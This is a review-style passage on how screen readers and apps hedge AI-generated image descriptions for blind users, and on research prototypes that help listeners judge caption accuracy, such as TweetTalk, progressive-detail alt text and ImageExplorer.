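Several companies begin every automatic description with a fixed hedge. Facebook uses "May be" because there is a margin for error, according to its *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021). Google's Chrome browser uses "Appears to be", and Google's *Using AI to give people who are blind the "full picture"* explains that the software gives a simpler description, or none, when its confidence is low. If there is no description, the screen reader announces "No description available", according to Google's *Get image descriptions on Chrome*.

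Microsoft's Edge browser also puts "Appears to be" before captions from the company's Computer Vision service, as described in Microsoft's *Appears to say* (2022). The 2017 experiment took its captions and confidence scores from the same service, and its researchers had recommended stating the chance of error. Because Edge's phrase is fixed, listeners can't tell from it how likely a particular caption is to be right.

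One product, the original version of Picture Smart in the JAWS screen reader, did vary its wording according to its confidence in each tag. For a photo of people on a beach, it listed "sky" among the tags that described the photo, "vacation" among those that "probably" did, and "ground" as the only one that "possibly" did. The newer version produces fluent paragraphs without these grades, though users can still use the old version. According to Freedom Scientific's *Picture Smart AI*, users can get descriptions from both ChatGPT and Claude, and they value this mainly because it helps them spot hallucinations, or details the AI has made up.

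The company's own samples show why comparing descriptions is useful but may not reveal which one is right. In the short description of the beach photo, one of the friends is playing the guitar. The long description describes each person but mentions no guitar. A listener who heard both would know that something was wrong, but not whether the guitar was real. In *Picture Smart Challenges*, Jones (2024) advises users to treat big differences as a sign that one or both descriptions are wrong, and never to rely on the feature alone for medical information.

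The developers of NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, put "Could be" before the AI descriptions in a test version because the software tended to hallucinate, according to NVDA's *Add warnings to AI image descriptions*. A member of an NVDA mailing list, replying to Shah (2026) in *Status of AI-powered image description feature*, explained that despite the hedge, the feature had been removed from the test version for the time being because testers had reported quality problems.

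Other warnings are separate from the descriptions. In its guide to VoiceOver's settings, Apple warns Mac users not to rely on image recognition where they could be harmed. Be My AI asks for another photo when it cannot get the information from the first, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, but the company puts its general warning about hallucinations in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Under those terms, users agree not to rely on the AI for medical matters such as reading a prescription dosage. Many respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey said they would use AI in this way.

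## Prototypes: do richer descriptions help people judge an image?

A listener who doubts a caption can ask for more information about the picture. The answer may expose a mistake, but only if the listener asks the right question and the answer doesn't come from the same faulty source. In *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text*, the full paper behind their 2018 article, Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2017) tested a good source, a person who can see the image.

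### Questioning someone who can see the picture

The researchers reused 85 tweets collected for the caption study. They paired crowd workers in a chat program called TweetTalk and showed the picture to only one worker in each pair. The other worker asked questions about it, wrote a description from the answers, and then saw the picture. The researchers ran three conversations about each tweet. One began with Microsoft's automatic caption, one with a human-corrected version, and one with no caption.

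Salisbury and colleagues also tried replacing the conversation with written answers to eight standard questions. Other workers then rated all the descriptions before and after seeing the picture, on the same five-point scale used for the captions.

| What the writer started from | Rating before seeing the picture | Rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic caption and conversation | 3.92 | 3.64 | −0.28 |
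| Corrected caption and conversation | 3.81 | 3.83 | +0.02 |
| Conversation only | 3.70 | 3.65 | −0.05 |
| Answers to the eight questions | 3.42 | 4.10 | +0.68 |

Ratings of the automatic captions alone had fallen by 1.06 points when raters saw the picture. Ratings of descriptions written after a conversation fell by only 0.28, so talking to a sighted person removed about three-quarters of the drop. Salisbury and colleagues stress the remaining drop, concluding that even a free conversation cannot completely undo the harm of a wrong caption and that giving no caption is often better than giving a wrong one.

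The first conclusion has reasonable support, because the drop was significantly larger than in conversations that began with a corrected caption. The second is weaker, since the researchers report no significant difference from conversations that began without a caption, and the two sets of descriptions ended up with almost the same rating (3.64 and 3.65). Starting from an automatic caption made a description sound more helpful than it was, but hardly made it worse. However, some of the 85 automatic captions were presumably accurate, so the average may understate the effect of a wrong caption.

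Salisbury and colleagues suggest that people trusted the first caption so much that they could not ask useful questions. Someone who believes the Clinton photo shows a skateboarder might ask what trick he is doing but not who is in the picture. The rules of the task may have made this worse, because sighted partners had to answer questions without writing a full description of their own. A friend would probably say at once that there was no skateboard.

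As in the caption ratings, sighted crowd workers presumably stood in for blind people. In the follow-up, seven blind or visually impaired people each held three conversations, all starting from an automatic caption. Raters scored these participants' descriptions 3.83 before seeing the picture and 3.80 after. The researchers found no significant difference in quality between these descriptions and the crowd workers', and took this as support for using crowd workers as stand-ins.

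However, a drop of 0.03 is only about a tenth of the drop among the crowd workers, so the check did not reproduce the lasting harm. It also could not rule out that harm, because it had only 21 conversations and members of the research team answered the questions. Blind people may also be better at this kind of questioning. One participant already regularly asked people on Twitter what their pictures showed.

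The eight standard questions came from an analysis of what the crowd workers had asked. They cover the people or objects in the picture, the setting, the action, the emotion, the visual style, any humor, whether the image is famous, and whether it is a meme. Collecting three answers to each question cost $1.20 per tweet, compared with up to 95 cents for a conversation, but everyone who comes across the image can use the answers.

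Raters gave descriptions based on these answers the lowest rating before seeing the picture and the highest afterward. Without the picture, they could not tell which descriptions would be most helpful. This is a problem for any study that asks people only how helpful or clear a description seems.

### Six alternatives to standard alt text

A year later, Morris and colleagues asked how a screen reader could present a richer description. They compared designs along five dimensions:

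- Interactivity is whether the listener only hears the description or can do something to get more.
- Stability is whether the description stays the same or changes over time.
- Representation is the form it takes, such as speech, sound effects, vibration or touch.
- Structure is whether it is free text or has labeled parts that a user can search.
- Personalization is whether everyone hears the same thing. For example, one listener might hear "your sister" where another hears "Jane Smith".

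Standard alt text is passive, static, unstructured, text-only and the same for everyone. The researchers built six prototypes that depart from it in different ways. The examples here apply five of them to a black and white photograph of a man, a woman and a baby in Wild West costumes, and the sixth, hyperlink, to a photo of the Washington Monument.

| Prototype | How it presents the picture |
|---|---|
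| Progressive detail | The first level is an ordinary caption. The second describes the clothes, such as the woman's floral hat. The third adds that the room looks like an old-fashioned saloon. |
| Multimedia | Saloon sound effects accompany the spoken caption. |
| Spatial | A finger moving across the tablet from left to right finds the woman, the baby and the man, each with a separate description. |
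| Categories | The listener can look up the image type, setting, number of people, action, emotion and humor. The emotion here is "nostalgic". |
| Question and answer | One listener has asked where the people are and received an answer. Another question, whether the baby is a boy or a girl, has no answer yet. |
| Hyperlink | A sound tells the listener that more information is available. Asking for it brings up the monument's shape, material and height. |

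The categories came from the earlier work with crowd workers. The question and answer prototype relates most clearly to errors because it is the only one whose description can change after publication. Morris and colleagues list correcting an automated system's mistakes as one reason to allow such changes. A user who doubted the skateboarder could ask whether there was really a skateboard, and later listeners would hear the question along with any answer. Even if nobody answered, they might learn that someone had doubts.

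In the prototype, the researchers typed in the answers themselves. They imagined a finished system sending questions to the person who posted the image, to friends or to crowd workers, all of whom could look at the picture. In an app like Be My AI, the software that wrote the description also answers questions about it.

### What fourteen users preferred

The researchers tested the progressive detail, spatial and multimedia prototypes but left out question and answer to keep sessions to an hour and a half. The participants were fourteen legally blind adults aged 25 to 65 from the Seattle area. Each explored four images with each prototype on a seven-inch Android tablet. The images represented four situations: studying a digital textbook, browsing social media, reading the news and shopping online.

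After each image, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I am confident that I understand the image" from 1 to 5. They also rated whether they would use the prototype in that situation. At the end, they ranked the three prototypes and standard alt text.

| | Progressive detail | Spatial | Standard alt text | Multimedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean preference rank (4 is best) | 3.79 | 2.86 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
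| Median confidence in understanding | 4.5 | 4.0 | Not rated | 3.5 |
| Median willingness to use | 5 | 5 | Not rated | 2.75 |

Eleven of the fourteen participants ranked progressive detail first, and it was the only prototype ranked significantly higher than standard alt text. Nine said they liked choosing how much to hear. One complained that standard alt text was "all or nothing".

Ten participants enjoyed using the spatial prototype to learn where things were in a picture, but it was easy to miss something. One woman exploring a photo of Mount Rushmore touched only two of the four presidents' faces, though she still guessed the monument correctly. The Twitter users in the earlier sessions had filled gaps similarly, but they had started from wrong captions. Four participants suggested adding a short overview of the whole image, which would also help people decide whether to explore it.

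Participants disagreed about the multimedia prototype. They said the sound made no difference to their understanding in about 70% of cases, improved it in 18% and reduced it in 12.5%. Some found the sounds silly or had trouble hearing the caption over them, while others liked the mood they created. One participant liked the idea when the sound came from the event in the photo. This condition is sensible because a sound effect added later can make a scene more vivid without giving any evidence of what the picture shows. Morris and colleagues also imagined that AI might one day choose the sounds. If the AI misidentified what was in a picture, the listener could hear a wrong caption along with sounds that matched the error.

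The test shows which formats people liked but little about trust. Morris and colleagues assumed that good descriptions were available and did not include wrong ones to see whether anyone would notice. The median confidence of 4.5 measures how well participants felt they understood the images, but the researchers did not check whether that understanding was right. Participants also did not rate their confidence with standard alt text, so it is unclear whether any prototype raised it.

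The researchers acknowledge that their measures were subjective. They write that before anyone adopts a new standard, studies should measure things like whether people can answer questions about an image or describe its layout. Those tests would be a clear improvement, but they would need to include some wrong descriptions to show whether a format helps people catch errors.

Richer descriptions could instead make an image harder to judge. The 2017 sessions had shown that people can feel sure of a wrong caption, and participants in the 2025 experiment with several descriptions took a lack of detail as a reason for doubt. If software mistook two otters for a bear and then added a second level of description about the bear's wet fur, the extra detail might make the mistake more convincing.

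Morris and colleagues expected the people who publish images to write most of the details, though they allowed for software doing it. Past experience suggests few people would. HTML 4 introduced the longdesc attribute, which let authors link an image to a longer description. Morris and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis of a billion online images in which fewer than 0.13% had the attribute, and 96% of those used it wrongly, for example by leaving it blank. For richer descriptions to become common, software will probably have to write most of them, and some will be wrong.

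### Using touch to question a caption

In 2022, Jaewook Lee, Jaylin Herskovitz, Yi-Hao Peng and Anhong Guo presented ImageExplorer, a system they designed to encourage skepticism toward imperfect AI captions. According to the University of Michigan's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls*, Guo wanted to combine several AI tools so that users could explore images in more detail and with more control.

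A user who uploads a picture to ImageExplorer gets a caption, a set of tags and a list of detected objects. The user can then move a finger over the screen to find each object, and a second layer describes the object's parts. The app guides users with audio cues and reports their progress to help them avoid missing anything. Microsoft's Seeing AI app also lets people explore images by touch, but with a single layer.

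Users can compare the caption with the layers. Someone who hears "a person holding a tennis racquet" could find the person, open the second layer and look for the racquet. If they can't find it, they have a reason to doubt the caption, though they might have missed the racquet or the software might have failed to detect it.

AI produces the labels that users touch as well as the captions, so the University of Michigan goes too far when it promotes the technology as a way to achieve "independent verification of captions". According to an unsigned online summary of *ImageExplorer Deployment*, a paper on the app's public release, the app combines Google and Amazon image recognition services with two other vision models. Different models make some different mistakes, so a conflict between a label and the caption is a useful warning. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, and a wrong label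 could make someone doubt a correct caption.

In *ImageAssist*, Nair, Zhu and Smith (2023) report that Lee and colleagues' participants found exploring images by touch mentally demanding and frustrating. To find out why, Nair's team built a similar system and gave it to two totally blind men. Both swept a finger back and forth across the whole screen but still missed parts of the pictures, and small objects close together were especially hard to tell apart. One complained that there was "no starting point".

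Nair and colleagues then added a menu of everything in the image, a beacon that guides the finger to a chosen item, hints about where to look, and a way to zoom in. Nine blind or low-vision people tried these tools. They used the menu mostly at the beginning and end of their exploration, and the beacon to find things they had missed. This addresses the problem of the racquet that a finger never reaches. But the researchers had labeled the images by hand in their first test to focus on how people explored. They wanted to make exploration easier, not to find out whether people would notice a wrong label.

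*ImageExplorer Deployment* (2024) reports how people used a public release of ImageExplorer outside a laboratory. Over 12 months, 371 people uploaded 651 images and explored them 694 times, using either touch or a text version that lists the same kind of information. On average, people uploaded fewer than two images each, and each image was explored about once. The researchers logged what people did in the app. Such logs can record which objects someone reached, but not whether the person believed the caption.

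According to the online summary, people chose text for 57.9% of explorations. They preferred touch for pictures of people, settings and documents, and text for objects and animals. When exploring by touch, they usually started at the center of the screen and worked outward. On average, users discovered only 39.1% of the objects in the first layer and 30.3% across all layers. Some may have stopped because they had learned enough, but they could not check the caption against objects they had not found.

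The summary also reports that 37.8% of captions were inaccurate among users who stopped using the app, compared with 28.4% among those who stayed. People may have noticed the errors and given up on the app, which would mean they lost trust in it as a whole rather than learning which captions to doubt. But the figures cannot show why people left. Poor photos, for example, could have both worsened the captions and made people less interested in using the app again.
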